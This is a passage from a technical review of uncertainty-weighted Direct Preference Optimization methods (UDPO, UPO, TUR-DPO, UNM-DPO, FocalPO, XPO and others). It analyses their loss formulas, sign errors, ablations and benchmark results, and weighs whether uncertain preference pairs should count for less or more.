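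The shift, the weight and the scale start with almost the same factor on a label for A, so a developer could hardly tell them apart from the first few steps, but they lead to margins of 0.79, 1.39 and 2.08. On a single label, the scaled loss raises the margin more slowly than plain DPO at first, and faster once the margin has passed about 1.55.

### Why weights matter when the optimum stays put

The first reason to use a weight that doesn't change the optimum is that training usually stops long before reaching it. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) train their final policies for 150 updates of 128 pairs each, from a set of 36,299 pairs. That is about half of one pass, so training uses each pair at most once.

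Suppose that a pair's margin grows in proportion to the slope of its own loss and that other pairs don't affect it. By the time a plain pair with one label reaches a margin of 1.31, a pair with a weight of 0.625 reaches 0.94. The difference keeps growing and levels off at log(1/0.625), or about 0.47. After long training, the weight therefore leaves the pair's margin about where a shift of 0.47 would.

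With an adaptive optimiser, only the differences between weights matter much. The optimiser rescales its steps to the size of recent gradients, so it would undo most of the effect of giving every pair a weight of 0.625.

The second reason is that no real policy can give every pair the margin it likes. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so raising one margin changes others. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, worked out what DPO does in this case. Let $n$ be the number of times that annotators compared a given pair, $p^*$ the true probability of one preference and $p_\theta$ the probability that the implicit reward gives it. With unlimited clean labels, minimising the DPO loss is the same as minimising

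$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} n \;\mathrm{KL}\big(p^* \,\|\, p_\theta\big)$$

over the reward functions that the policy class can express. If one of them fits all the preferences, every KL term is zero there and the counts don't matter. If none does, DPO has to compromise, and the counts determine who gives way. A pair weight multiplies $n$, so under misspecification it does move the optimum.

Gopalan and colleagues' example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The reference policy gives them equal probability, and the policy class has a single parameter θ, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Raising the first response's probability therefore always lowers the second's. They show that if annotators compare the first response with the third far more often than the other pairs, DPO ranks the first response above the second, which is the best, even when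 no data is mislabelled. The policy's average reward then falls below that of the reference policy.

Weights could easily do the same, as some added numbers show. Let β be 1 and let all three comparisons be equally frequent. With equal weights, θ settles at about −0.43, so the best response becomes the most likely and the average reward rises from 2 to 2.17. Now suppose that the uncertainty estimator assigns high uncertainty to the best response, perhaps because it is unusual, and so lowers the weight of both comparisons that contain it. The order of the responses by likelihood reverses once those two weights fall below about 0.27, with the third left at 1. With both weights at 0.05, θ is about 0.63 and the average reward is 1.86, which is lower than with no training.

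The proof uses a linear approximation that is accurate for large β, and its one-parameter policy is a gross simplification. Fisch and colleagues' analysis oversimplifies in the opposite direction, with a free parameter for every response. Language models are in between, so a weight probably affects both how fast they learn a pair and the policy they end up with.

### UDPO: weights from a reward model

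Lee, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction Following in Language Models through Proxy-Based Uncertainty Estimation*, introduced uncertainty-aware DPO (UDPO), which multiplies the plain loss by a weight and changes nothing else in it. They first train a reward model on 432,750 public comparisons. They then run it on each pair many times with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and so obtain a spread of preference probabilities. From the spread they compute a number U, at most e (about 2.72), which combines epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The weight is

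$$w = \frac{e - U}{\text{average of } (e - U)}$$

If the data consisted of two pairs with U = 1.0 and U = 1.5, their weights would be 1.17 and 0.83. Dividing by the average keeps the mean weight at 1, so UDPO redistributes learning between pairs without reducing the total.

U is the same whichever response the annotator picked, so weighting by it leaves the optimum unchanged, but the weight also cannot detect a misclick. If the reward model scores B above A with low uncertainty and the annotator picked A by mistake, U is low and the wrong label gets an above-average weight. Lee and colleagues seem aware of the problem, since they suggest that discarding pairs in which the reward model scores the rejected response higher might help further.

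They tested UDPO on Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters and on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with those of the same model before preference training. In the scores below, 100 means a tie and 200 means the trained model won every comparison.

| Model and preference data | DPO, Vicuna-Bench | UDPO, Vicuna-Bench | DPO, MT-Bench | UDPO, MT-Bench |
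|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, Anthropic Helpful | 100.0 | 107.5 | 98.8 | 102.5 |
| Pythia 1.4B, Synthetic GPT-J | 121.3 | 120.0 | 101.3 | 102.5 |
| Pythia 1.4B, OpenAI Summarize | 105.0 | 115.0 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B, Anthropic Helpful | 103.8 | 111.3 | 104.4 | 105.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, Dolly | 146.3 | 160.0 | 117.5 | 116.3 |
| Llama 2 13B, Dolly | 122.5 | 138.8 | 110.6 | 120.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, Anthropic Helpful | 146.3 | 152.5 | 123.8 | 130.6 |

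UDPO does better than DPO in most of the results, but some of the runs differ in more than the weight. For the smaller Pythia model, Lee and colleagues let the learning rate decay under DPO but kept it constant under UDPO, so UDPO also trained with larger steps late in the run. They state that the 6.9-billion-parameter model had the same schedule under both losses. On Vicuna-Bench, that model gained three wins and had three fewer losses in 80 comparisons, which could easily be chance. The Llama 2 runs seem to have omitted the decay throughout, and are probably the best evidence for the weight. Even in those runs, the order of the data mattered about as much as the weight. For Llama 2 7B on Dolly, ordering the pairs by increasing aleatoric uncertainty raised plain DPO's MT-Bench score from 117.5 to 138.1. Adding the UDPO weight to that ordering lowered the score to 124.4.

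### UPO: selecting pairs and softening labels

In iterative preference training, the current policy generates new responses, a reward model ranks them, and the resulting pairs are used to train the next round. The labels are therefore only as reliable as the reward model. *Self-Evolutionary Large Language Models through Uncertainty-Enhanced Preference Optimization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduces UPO to filter these labels.

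For each prompt, the policy writes at least four responses and the reward model sorts them. Wang and colleagues keep pairs whose winner ranks high and whose loser ranks low. A separate classifier, the estimator, then reads the prompt and both responses and predicts whether the label is right. They run it ten times with dropout and measure how much the predictions differ between runs. Pairs on which the runs agree have a greater chance of entering the training set, although a few uncertain pairs go in as well. The policy then trains on the selected pairs with a smoothed label:

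$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UPO}} = -(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(\rho) - \alpha\log\sigma(-\rho), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{P+1}$$

Here P is the pair's sampling probability, and α replaces ε. A more reliable pair correctly gets a larger P and a smaller α, but the range of α is wrong. P is never above 1, so α is never below one half, and the reversed label always gets at least as much weight as the original. Setting the slope to zero gives an optimal margin of log P. With 10,000 equally reliable pairs, P is 0.0001 and the optimal margin is −9.2, so the policy would learn to prefer the rejected response in every pair.

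Two other formulas look misprinted. A constant μ, which should control how strongly the sampling favours reliable pairs, appears in both the numerator and the denominator of P and cancels. An extra term that should raise the probability of the chosen response lacks its minus sign, so minimising it would lower that probability. The results below can hardly have come from the loss as printed, and anyone reproducing UPO would have to guess the real formula for α.

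Wang and colleagues used UPO to train Zephyr-7B on 61,000 labelled prompts from UltraFeedback and three rounds of new pairs. They report a length-adjusted win rate of 13.0% against GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 as the judge, compared with 9.1% for DPO. The MT-Bench score rose from 6.79 to 7.02 out of 10. For mathematics, they combined UPO with a version of DPO that compares single reasoning steps, and trained Qwen2-7B. Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 88.9% on the school problems in GSM8K and from 55.8% to 56.3% on the competition problems in MATH.

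Their ablation separates the two uses of uncertainty, which makes it one of the more informative experiments in this literature:

| Variant | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full UPO | 13.04 | 7.02 | 88.9 | 56.3 |
| No label smoothing (α = 0) | 12.70 | 6.94 | 88.0 | 55.8 |
| No estimator, all pairs kept | 10.84 | 6.52 | 87.1 | 54.7 |

Choosing the pairs accounts for 1.9 points of UPO's gain on AlpacaEval, and smoothing for 0.3. Selecting pairs is the same as giving each one a weight of 0 or 1, so most of the gain comes from weighting. A simpler rule, taking the pair with the widest gap in reward, might provide much of the same benefit. On pairs with known answers, sampling by uncertainty reduced the share of wrong labels by more than 20% compared with random choice, but by only a little over 3% compared with the simpler rule.

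Smoothing with a sound formula has not done well either. Kim and colleagues' margin matching method (MMPO) sets a soft target from how strongly the annotators preferred the winner. In Khorasani and colleagues' reimplementation, the target margin is 2.2, 4.4 or 6.6, depending on that strength. It won between 44.5% and 49.1% of comparisons against plain DPO. A finite target has little chance to help in half a pass through the data, because few margins will have had time to grow past it.

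### TUR-DPO: a weight, a shift and a doubtful sign

*TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026), published at ICML, combines a weight with a shift. An automatic procedure breaks each response into three to six claims and draws a graph of which claims support which. The graph gets a "topology" score, which is high if the claims lead to the conclusion without circular reasoning, contradictions or unsupported steps. A semantic score covers correctness and success at the task.

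The uncertainty of a response also comes from its graph. Its epistemic part is the variation between three extractions with slightly different prompts, and its aleatoric part is the average doubt of a verifier about whether each claim is true. (Variation between extractions measures how stable the extractor is, which isn't quite the same as ignorance about the reward.) The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TUR}} = -w\log\sigma\big(\rho + \gamma\,(s_w - s_l)\big), \qquad s = a\,s_{\text{sem}} + (1-a)\,s_{\text{topo}} - \lambda u$$

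where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the combined scores of the chosen and rejected responses, and $a$, γ and λ are constants. (The semantic and topology scores first go through linear rescalings, omitted here.) The weight is $\tau_w/(1+\bar u)$, with $\bar u$ the average uncertainty of the two responses, clipped to lie between 0.05 and 1. For A and B this gives the 0.625 of the worked example if $\tau_w$ is 1, and 0.75 at the default of 1.2.

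Because $\bar u$ is an average, the weight does not depend on which response won. Abas and colleagues state that, when this holds, the weighted loss still recovers the right preference probabilities. For weights correlated with mislabelling, they bound the bias by a multiple of $(1 - w_{\min})$ times the share of wrong labels. At the default $w_{\min}$ of 0.05, $1 - w_{\min}$ is 0.95, so clipping the weights at this minimum hardly tightens the bound.

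### Checking the sign

The shift in TUR-DPO contains −λu, which looks like the penalty from the previous section. The derivation of that penalty works for any term $g$ added to the reward that the policy should maximise, and leads to the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\rho - (g_w - g_l)\big)$$

A bonus in the reward appears inside σ with a minus sign, and a penalty appears with a plus sign. The additive loss follows this rule, since $g = -u$ gives $+(u_w - u_l)$, and so does the length penalty in *Disentangling Length from Quality*. Amini and colleagues' offset method subtracts its offset, which acts as a bonus for the better response and widens the margin.

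TUR-DPO adds $\gamma(s_w - s_l)$, but the rule requires subtracting it. With the default γ = 1 and λ = 0.5, and equal semantic and topology scores, the term for A and B is −0.3. The initial factor on a label for A rises from 0.50 to 0.57, and the margin settles at 1.69. A properly derived penalty of the same size would give a factor of 0.43 and a margin of 1.09. The printed loss thus rewards uncertainty. It also reverses the effect of the score's other components, removing sound reasoning from what the policy learns just as the length penalty removes length.

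This contradicts the theory in Abas and colleagues' appendix. In the appendix, the policy maximises γs under a KL penalty, and the optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\beta\gamma s}$, so responses with higher scores should become more likely. They claim that minimising the loss moves the policy towards this optimum, but with a plus sign in the loss, it moves the policy away. Also, the appendix divides the KL term by β, whereas the loss corresponds to multiplying it by β.

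The simplest explanation is a sign error in the printed formula. If the code subtracts the term, the whole score, including the uncertainty penalty, has the right sign. Two of the paper's results fit this explanation better. TUR-DPO raised the average structure score from 60.8 to 70.4 on the paper's scale, which would be strange for a loss that discourages structure. With 20% of the labels deliberately flipped, it also reached 55.9% accuracy on GSM8K, against 47.6% for DPO. The weight cannot explain this gap, because flipping a label does not change the weight. The printed shift would make training more sensitive to flipped labels, since it enlarges the update when the chosen response has the lower score, while a subtracted shift would shrink that update.

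### What the TUR-DPO experiments isolate

Abas and colleagues trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, identified only as Family A and Family B, on 614,000 pairs from six tasks. For the reasoning and question-answering tasks, a language model ranked four generated answers to produce the pairs. Their method raised accuracy over DPO from 58.7% to 62.8% on GSM8K, from 33.4% to 36.0% on a subset of MATH, and from 41.8% to 45.1% on open questions. In their human evaluation, the lead on open questions was only 0.7 points (45.7 against 45.0).

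| Variant | GSM8K | Open questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.7 | 41.8 | 0.101 |
| Weight only (γ = 0) | 58.9 | 42.1 | 0.091 |
| Shift only (no weight) | 60.3 | 43.4 | 0.105 |
| Full TUR-DPO | 62.8 | 45.1 | 0.087 |

The weight alone adds 0.2 points to the GSM8K score. The test has 1,319 problems, so a single score has a standard error of about 1.4 points and the gain is too small to distinguish from zero. The weight adds 2.5 points when combined with the shift. Perhaps the two reinforce each other, for example because the weight protects the policy from scores based on unstable graphs, but Abas and colleagues do not test this explanation. The weight affects calibration more consistently, lowering the error with and without the shift.

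Abas and colleagues vary λ and find that calibration improves up to λ = 0.5, but their ablation doesn't separate the penalty −λu from the semantic and topology scores. TUR-DPO's gains are therefore weak evidence that uncertainty penalties themselves help.

### UNM-DPO: a scale for each prompt

Khorasani and colleagues' method, uncertainty-normalised margin DPO (UNM-DPO), divides the margin by a learned prompt scale. It also uses the strength of each preference, which the other methods ignore. In the HelpSteer datasets, annotators recorded how strongly they preferred the winner on a scale from 1 to 3. Stronger preferences seem to be more reliable. When the other annotators agreed on a winner but preferred it only weakly, a further annotator agreed with them 96% of the time, compared with 100% when their preference was stronger.

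UNM-DPO turns the strength $k$ into a margin $m = \tau k$, with τ = 1 by default, and subtracts it, as the offset method does. That leaves a choice of whether to subtract before or after dividing by $q$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\rho}{q} - m\Big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{WR}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\rho - m}{q}\Big)$$

Khorasani and colleagues call the first "advantage-only" and the second "whole-residual". Suppose that an annotator preferred A with strength 2 and that $q$ is 1.5. The advantage-only loss raises the threshold for a noisy prompt, so the expression inside σ turns positive when ρ exceeds 3. In the whole-residual loss, the threshold stays at 2, and $q$ changes only how sharply the loss responds on either side of it. The initial factors are 0.59 and 0.53 respectively, compared with 0.88 when $q$ is 1. Neither loss has a finite minimum for a single label,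 so training does not settle at the threshold.

Dividing ρ by $q$ is the same as replacing β by β/q for that prompt. Prompts with a large $q$ get a smaller β, which gives the policy more freedom to move away from the reference on those prompts.

### Can the data reveal the scale?

In an early attempt to learn $q$ together with the policy, Khorasani and colleagues found that nearly every prompt ended up with a $q$ close to the permitted maximum of 2. The average was 1.99, with a standard deviation of 0.015. Most margins were still below their thresholds, and for such pairs a larger $q$ always lowers the loss.

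Their theorem states when $q$ can be determined under the whole-residual loss. Suppose we know the exact value of $t = (\Delta r - m)/q$ for every comparison on one prompt, where $\Delta r$ is the reward gap. If there is only one comparison, with $m = 2$ and $t = -0.5$, we can't determine $q$, because $q = 1$ with $\Delta r = 1.5$ and $q = 2$ with $\Delta r = 1$ both fit exactly.

Three comparisons can settle the matter. If the prompt has responses a, b and c, the reward gap from a to b plus the gap from b to c must equal the gap from a to c. Adding the first two values of $t$ and subtracting the third therefore cancels the rewards and leaves

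$$t_{ab} + t_{bc} - t_{ac} = -\frac{m_{ab} + m_{bc} - m_{ac}}{q}$$

If all three margins are 1, the right-hand side is −1/q and the scale can be read off. If they are 1, 1 and 2, it is zero and $q$ remains unknown. In general, the comparisons determine $q$ and the reward gaps if and only if there is no function $h$ that gives each response a number such that

$$m = h(\text{chosen}) - h(\text{rejected})$$

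for every comparison on the prompt. When such an $h$ exists, a change in $q$ can hide in the rewards. To see this, multiply $q$ by any positive number $c$ and replace each reward $r$ by $cr + (1-c)h$. Every $t$ stays the same. A single pair of distinct responses always has such an $h$. Two records of the same pair with different strengths do not, so they also fix the scale.

Khorasani and colleagues then checked how often their data meet the condition. Excluding two records that compare a response with itself, none of HelpSteer2's 6,765 prompts meet it, and 12 of HelpSteer3's 22,756 do. Even for those 12, the theorem assumes exact values of $t$, which preference labels do not provide. So for almost every prompt, its own comparisons are not enough to determine whether it is noisy or has a different gap in reward.

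### Five auxiliary policies

UNM-DPO avoids this problem by sharing information between prompts with similar features. Khorasani and colleagues divide the prompts into five groups and train five auxiliary policies, each on four of the groups, with $q$ fixed at 1. They use each auxiliary policy to compute the implicit margins for the group left out of its training. They then train a small network to map prompt features to values of $q$ that minimise the whole-residual loss on these margins. The values are kept between 0.5 and 2, with a geometric mean of 1 over the training prompts, and a mild penalty pulls each one towards 1. Khorasani and colleagues then freeze the network and use its values of $q$ to train the final policy.

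A pair whose margin falls short of its bar favours a larger $q$, and one that clears the bar favours a smaller $q$. The scale $q$ is therefore large for the kinds of prompt on which the auxiliary policies do badly. Noisy labels are one possible cause, but a hard task or weak auxiliary policies would also make $q$ large. Khorasani and colleagues note that $q$ need not equal the annotators' noise. They give an example in which the margins of two prompts clear the bar by exactly the same amount, but making the two scales unequal still lowers the loss.

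Response length is another possible cause. Implicit rewards are sums over tokens, so prompts whose answers vary more in length can get a larger $q$ even if their margins per token are identical. The best-performing variant, ULNM-DPO-WR, first divides each response's log ratio by the number of tokens in the response.

### Does the scale help?

The main experiments use HelpSteer3, with Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. A separate reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored each policy's answers against those of a DPO policy with the same number of final updates. For the 8-billion model, the win rates against DPO were:

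| Method | 400 prompts | 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Strength margin only (q = 1) | 58.1% | 54.8% |
| Advantage-only, learned q | 54.5% | 53.3% |
| Whole-residual, learned q | 59.4% | 55.8% |
| Whole-residual per token, q = 1 | 62.0% | 56.6% |
| Whole-residual per token, learned q | 68.0% | 65.3% |

The last two rows differ only in $q$, so they test the uncertainty term better than UDPO or TUR-DPO does. The learned scale adds 6 points on the first set of prompts and nearly 9 on the second. In a direct comparison, it beat the constant scale in 57.7% of cases (95% interval 54.3% to 61.0%). It also did better on AlpacaEval with a different judge, GPT-4.1, where the length-adjusted win rate was 21.6% with the learned scale, 17.8% with the constant one and 16.4% for DPO. All of these runs used the same random seed, and the intervals reflect only the choice of prompts, so repeating the runs with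 another seed could give rather different results.

Without the division by length, the scale barely helped the 8-billion model. The whole-residual loss, with a $q$ fitted to the smaller model's auxiliary policies, gained about one point, and the advantage-only loss did worse than the strength margin alone. The scale helped the 1-billion model more, raising its win rate on the 800 prompts from 50.6% with the margin alone to 56.9% with the advantage-only loss and 55.9% with the whole-residual loss.

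It is less clear whether $q$ helps *because* it measures uncertainty. For the small model, Khorasani and colleagues also derived $q$ from a predicted spread of annotators' judgements. The predictions had a correlation of only 0.015 with the actual spread on held-out prompts. The whole-residual loss with this scale still won 56.0% and 54.4% of comparisons against DPO, while the strength margin alone won 50.5% and 50.6%. The intervals are wide, but a scale that barely tracks disagreement should not have helped if $q$ works by measuring disagreement. Shuffling the values of $q$ across prompts would be a simple way to test this.

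## Whether uncertain pairs should count for less or for more

UDPO and TUR-DPO reduce a pair's weight when its reward is uncertain, whereas researchers who study which labels to buy usually seek out uncertain pairs. Both sides can cite experiments, but much of the evidence concerns pairs that the policy ranks wrongly or decisively rather than pairs it is unsure about.

### The case for less weight

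The argument for reducing the influence of uncertain pairs in the loss is that they are more often mislabelled, and that DPO updates the model most strongly on pairs it ranks against their labels. Bad labels on uncertain pairs would then do disproportionate damage.

Uncertain pairs will contain more errors if annotators err mainly when two answers are close. The HelpSteer data mildly support this, since annotators agreed slightly less often about weak preferences. But these errors do little harm, because the policy only learns to prefer an answer that is nearly as good.

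Misclicks are different, since they hit all pairs equally. Suppose that they reverse 20% of labels, and let $p$ be the probability that a careful annotator would choose the labelled winner. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the label is a misclick is

$$\frac{0.2\,(1-p)}{0.2\,(1-p) + 0.8\,p}$$

When a good model gives the labeled preference a probability of $p$ = 0.5, the chance that the label is wrong is 20%. That is the same as for the dataset as a whole, so an even prediction is no reason to suspect the label. A label is suspect when the model confidently ranks the pair the other way. At $p$ = 0.05, for example, the chance that the label is wrong is 83%.

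DPO updates the policy most strongly on pairs that the policy confidently ranks in the wrong order. These are therefore different from the uncertain pairs, unless the uncertainty estimate comes from a separate model that happens to be unsure about the pairs the policy gets confidently wrong.

### Two methods that discount disagreement

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, act on the second premise. They cite a finding by Chen and colleagues that DPO rarely corrects the pairs a model ranks wrongly before training, despite pushing hardest on them. FocalPO multiplies the loss by $p^\gamma$, where $p = \sigma(\rho)$ is now the policy's own prediction and γ is 0.05. The gradient factor becomes

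$$(1-p)\;p^{\gamma}\,(1+\gamma\log p)$$

FocalPO's gradient factor is 93% of plain DPO's at $p$ = 0.5 and 79% at $p$ = 0.1. Liu and colleagues write that pairs with margins close to zero get the highest weight, but their formula peaks at a margin of about −2.2. FocalPO therefore reduces the influence of wrongly ranked pairs but still gives them more than pairs with margins near zero.

It raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 48.2% to 54.7% for Llama-3-Instruct 8B, and from 20.6% to 22.5% for Mistral 7B. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the gains were 1.5 and 0.7 points. Liu and colleagues also tried the opposite emphasis, which did worse than DPO. However, they used an exponent of 1 for that test and 0.05 for their own method, so they compared a strong change in one direction with a mild change in the other. They also didn't measure which labels were wrong,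 so a wrongly ranked pair in their data might be mislabelled or just difficult.

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, flip labels at random to control the error rate. They show that weights can restore the margin that clean labels would give, but only if the two possible labels for a pair get different weights. With 20% flips, an 80–20 split between A and B becomes 68–32, and the margin settles at 0.75 instead of 1.39. Weighting labels for B 0.53 times as much as labels for A restores the margin to 1.39. If annotators split evenly, symmetric flips leave the split even, so both labels should get the same weight.

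Qu and colleagues' method, PACMR-DPO, learns the weights. A small network takes a pair's implicit margin and the sum of its two implicit rewards, and outputs a weight. Because the network has no clean labels to learn from, they translate prompts into Chinese and back, and train it so that the updated policy ranks the responses the same way for the reworded prompt as for the original. This consistency does not guarantee that the ranking is correct. The check excludes pairs with predictions between 0.4 and 0.6.

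PACMR-DPO was tested by training Llama-2-7B for one pass with 20%, 30% or 40% of labels flipped. GPT-5.1 compared the model's answers to 800 prompts with those of a model trained with plain DPO. On summaries, PACMR-DPO won 61–62% of comparisons at all three noise levels. On dialogue, it won 65%, 74% and 41% as noise increased. In the last case, plain DPO won 17% and the rest were ties. Label smoothing, which is meant for this kind of noise, lost more often than it won in all six settings.

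When 20% of the summary labels were flipped, the learned weight averaged 0.72 for intact labels and 0.33 for flipped ones. With 40% flipped on dialogue, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so telling good labels from bad can hardly explain the gain there. On summaries, a fixed weight of σ(ρ) did about as well as the learned weight at 30% flips (61.5% against 61.1%) but clearly worse at 40% (49.4% against 61.1%).

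The gradient factors show that this has little to do with penalising uncertainty. The last row is a hypothetical weight that does penalise it and falls to zero as the prediction approaches 0.5.

| Weight on the pair | ρ = −3 (ranked wrongly) | ρ = 0 (undecided) | ρ = 3 (ranked correctly) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain DPO) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| FocalPO | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Fixed σ(ρ) | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
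| Twice the distance of σ(ρ) from 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The fixed weight that helped against flipped labels gives undecided pairs the most influence. The hypothetical weight removes their influence but keeps most of the influence of wrongly ranked pairs.

Data that identify the annotators allow a more direct correction. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates the reliability of each of the 227 annotators in the MultiPref dataset. With this correction, Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 36.7% to 41.1%. This supports discounting unreliable labels regardless of how sure the policy is about the pair.

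### The case for more weight

The opposing argument, that uncertain pairs should count for more, comes from active learning, the study of which examples to label when labels are expensive. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes its main idea as choosing questions that quickly reduce epistemic uncertainty. If a model correctly gives A a 95% chance of winning, the next label carries 0.29 bits of information on average. At 50%, it carries a full bit. Discounting the second pair therefore shifts training toward what the policy has already learned. It can also perpetuate the uncertainty. If the policy is uncertain about tax law because it has seen few examples, discounting those examples can leave it uncertain after training.

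*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) gives this a formal version. It describes each response by a list of features $\phi$, assumes that the reward is linear in them, and asks annotators about the pair with the largest

$$b = \lVert \phi(a) - \phi(a') \rVert_{H^{-1}}$$

The matrix $H$ records what earlier comparisons have covered. The uncertainty $b$ is large if the two responses differ in ways that those comparisons did not cover. Asking for preferences on such pairs quickly reduces the uncertainty across all prompts, which limits how far the final policy can be from the best one.

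In practice, methods differ in how they treat uncertainty. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) first looks for prompts on which the model's output is unpredictable, but then prefers pairs with *large* differences in implicit reward, on the ground that a confident error produces a large and useful update. *CoAct* (2026), which uses this method as a baseline, describes it as choosing the *smallest* differences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) has the policy label the pairs it is confident about. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares a two-stage rule like that of *Active Preference Learning* with random choice in online DPO, at equal budgets. As its title suggests, random choice is hard to beat.

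A second annotator's verdict is new evidence, but doubling the weight of the first verdict counts the same person twice. The information argument is therefore a good reason to label unfamiliar pairs and keep the labels, though it doesn't by itself justify a weight above 1.

### Preference variance favours decisive prompts

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, find that prompts with high "preference variance" are the most valuable for DPO. They sample five responses to a prompt, use a reward model to predict the preference probability for every pair, and take the variance of these probabilities. Each pair counts in both orders, so the mean is always 0.5. If every prediction is 0.95 one way and 0.05 the other, the variance is 0.2025. If they are 0.55 and 0.45, it is 0.0025. High variance thus means that the reward model makes decisive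 predictions. It doesn't measure how much that model might be mistaken, so the finding doesn't directly support giving uncertain pairs more weight.

Guo and colleagues also state a theorem that bounds the size of a prompt's DPO gradient by a constant times the cube root of the variance, computed with the policy's implicit rewards. As stated, the theorem fails at the first training step, when every implicit prediction is 0.5, so the variance is zero but the gradient is not. A second theorem uses the external reward model and adds an error term. At the first step, this term exceeds 0.25, the largest possible variance, if any response's reward is more than 0.125 from zero. The evidence for the measure therefore comes from the experiments.

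Guo and colleagues trained on the half of the prompts with the highest variance, a random half, or the half with the lowest variance. The scores are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Model and prompts | Highest half | Random half | Lowest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2 | 34.9 | 34.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2 | 33.6 | 32.9 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2 | 31.0 | 30.1 |
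| Mistral 7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5 | 29.1 | 28.2 |

The order is the same in every row, though some gaps are tiny. In another experiment, training on the top tenth of UltraFeedback's prompts with their original labels gave 34.3%, against 32.5% for the full dataset. Guo and colleagues report no random tenth for comparison, so the smaller size alone might explain the gain. They call the original labels human, but the labels came from GPT-4, as Liu and colleagues note.

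If anything, the results support giving less weight to pairs that a reward model scores as even. They cannot show how to weight pairs that the reward model lacks the information to compare, because a single model can predict 0.5 in either case.

### Optimism, with and without new labels

Caution may suit a fixed dataset, while optimism may suit training that can collect new labels. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) argue for optimism in the latter case in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*. Online DPO trains on fresh responses from the current policy, but if the reference policy hardly ever produces the best response, nobody gets to label it. Xie and colleagues construct an example with only two possible responses in which online DPO can stay well short of the optimum for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, or about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01.

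Their method, XPO, adds one term to the loss:

$$\alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i)$$

The responses $\tilde y_i$ are earlier samples from the reference policy. Minimising the term makes them less likely, which frees probability for responses that the policy has rarely sampled. Sampling one of these improves the policy if the response is good, and the next label reveals the mistake if it is bad. Xie and colleagues prove that the number of rounds XPO needs does not have to grow exponentially as β shrinks. XPO does not estimate uncertainty for individual pairs.

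After three rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, XPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 27.3% for the same procedure without the extra term. On Arena-Hard the scores were 27.2% and 24.9%. Xie and colleagues warn that a different random seed can shift these win rates by 3 to 4 points. The advantage could therefore be noise, and the proof is better evidence for XPO than these results are.

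On a fixed dataset, the same term would push probability towards text that no annotator has judged, and no later label would correct the result. This drift makes DPO overoptimise, so the reconciliation seems right about this form of optimism.

*Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty to strengthen rather than weaken learning from fixed datasets. It studies models that describe images and sometimes invent objects. For each token (a word or part of a word), the method finds the token that the model would predict from a blurred image. It then gives the model the clear image and subtracts the actual token's score from the score of the blurred-image prediction. A high value suggests that the model is relying on language patterns instead of the image.

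In chosen responses, uncertain tokens that depend little on the image get up to 1.3 times the usual weight. In rejected responses, uncertain tokens that depend strongly on the image get as little as 0.7 times the usual weight, so that training doesn't erase correct visual knowledge. The weights apply to the policy's log-probabilities but not to the reference's, so both changes also lower the pair's starting margin and raise its gradient factor above 0.5, which makes pairs with many such tokens count for more.

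With LLaVA-v1.5-7B and 5,700 pairs of human feedback, the share of hallucinated answers on MMHal-Bench fell from 60% under DPO to 48%. With 16,000 pairs of AI feedback, it fell only from 38% to 37%. Extra weight on uncertain pairs should matter less once more data has reduced the uncertainty, although the two datasets also differ in whether humans or AI gave the feedback. The change to the chosen responses produced most of the gain.

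Optimism probably works here because the chosen descriptions are mostly true. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the uncertain words are "other people", and there are people in the distant background. The label correctly describes something the model hasn't learned to recognize, so giving the pair more weight makes sense even though the dataset is fixed. The reliability of the label seems to matter more than whether new labels are available.

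### Two pairs with a prediction of 0.5

The other proposed reconciliation is to give a pair less weight when its uncertainty comes from label noise, and to collect more data when it comes from a lack of relevant training data. For example, a model might predict a preference probability of 0.5 for each of two pairs. In the first, 100 annotators split evenly between a terse summary and a detailed one. The second contains two contradictory answers about Portuguese tax law, and the training data has nothing similar. Here, the true probability of preferring the first tax answer is equally likely to be 0.95 or 0.05.

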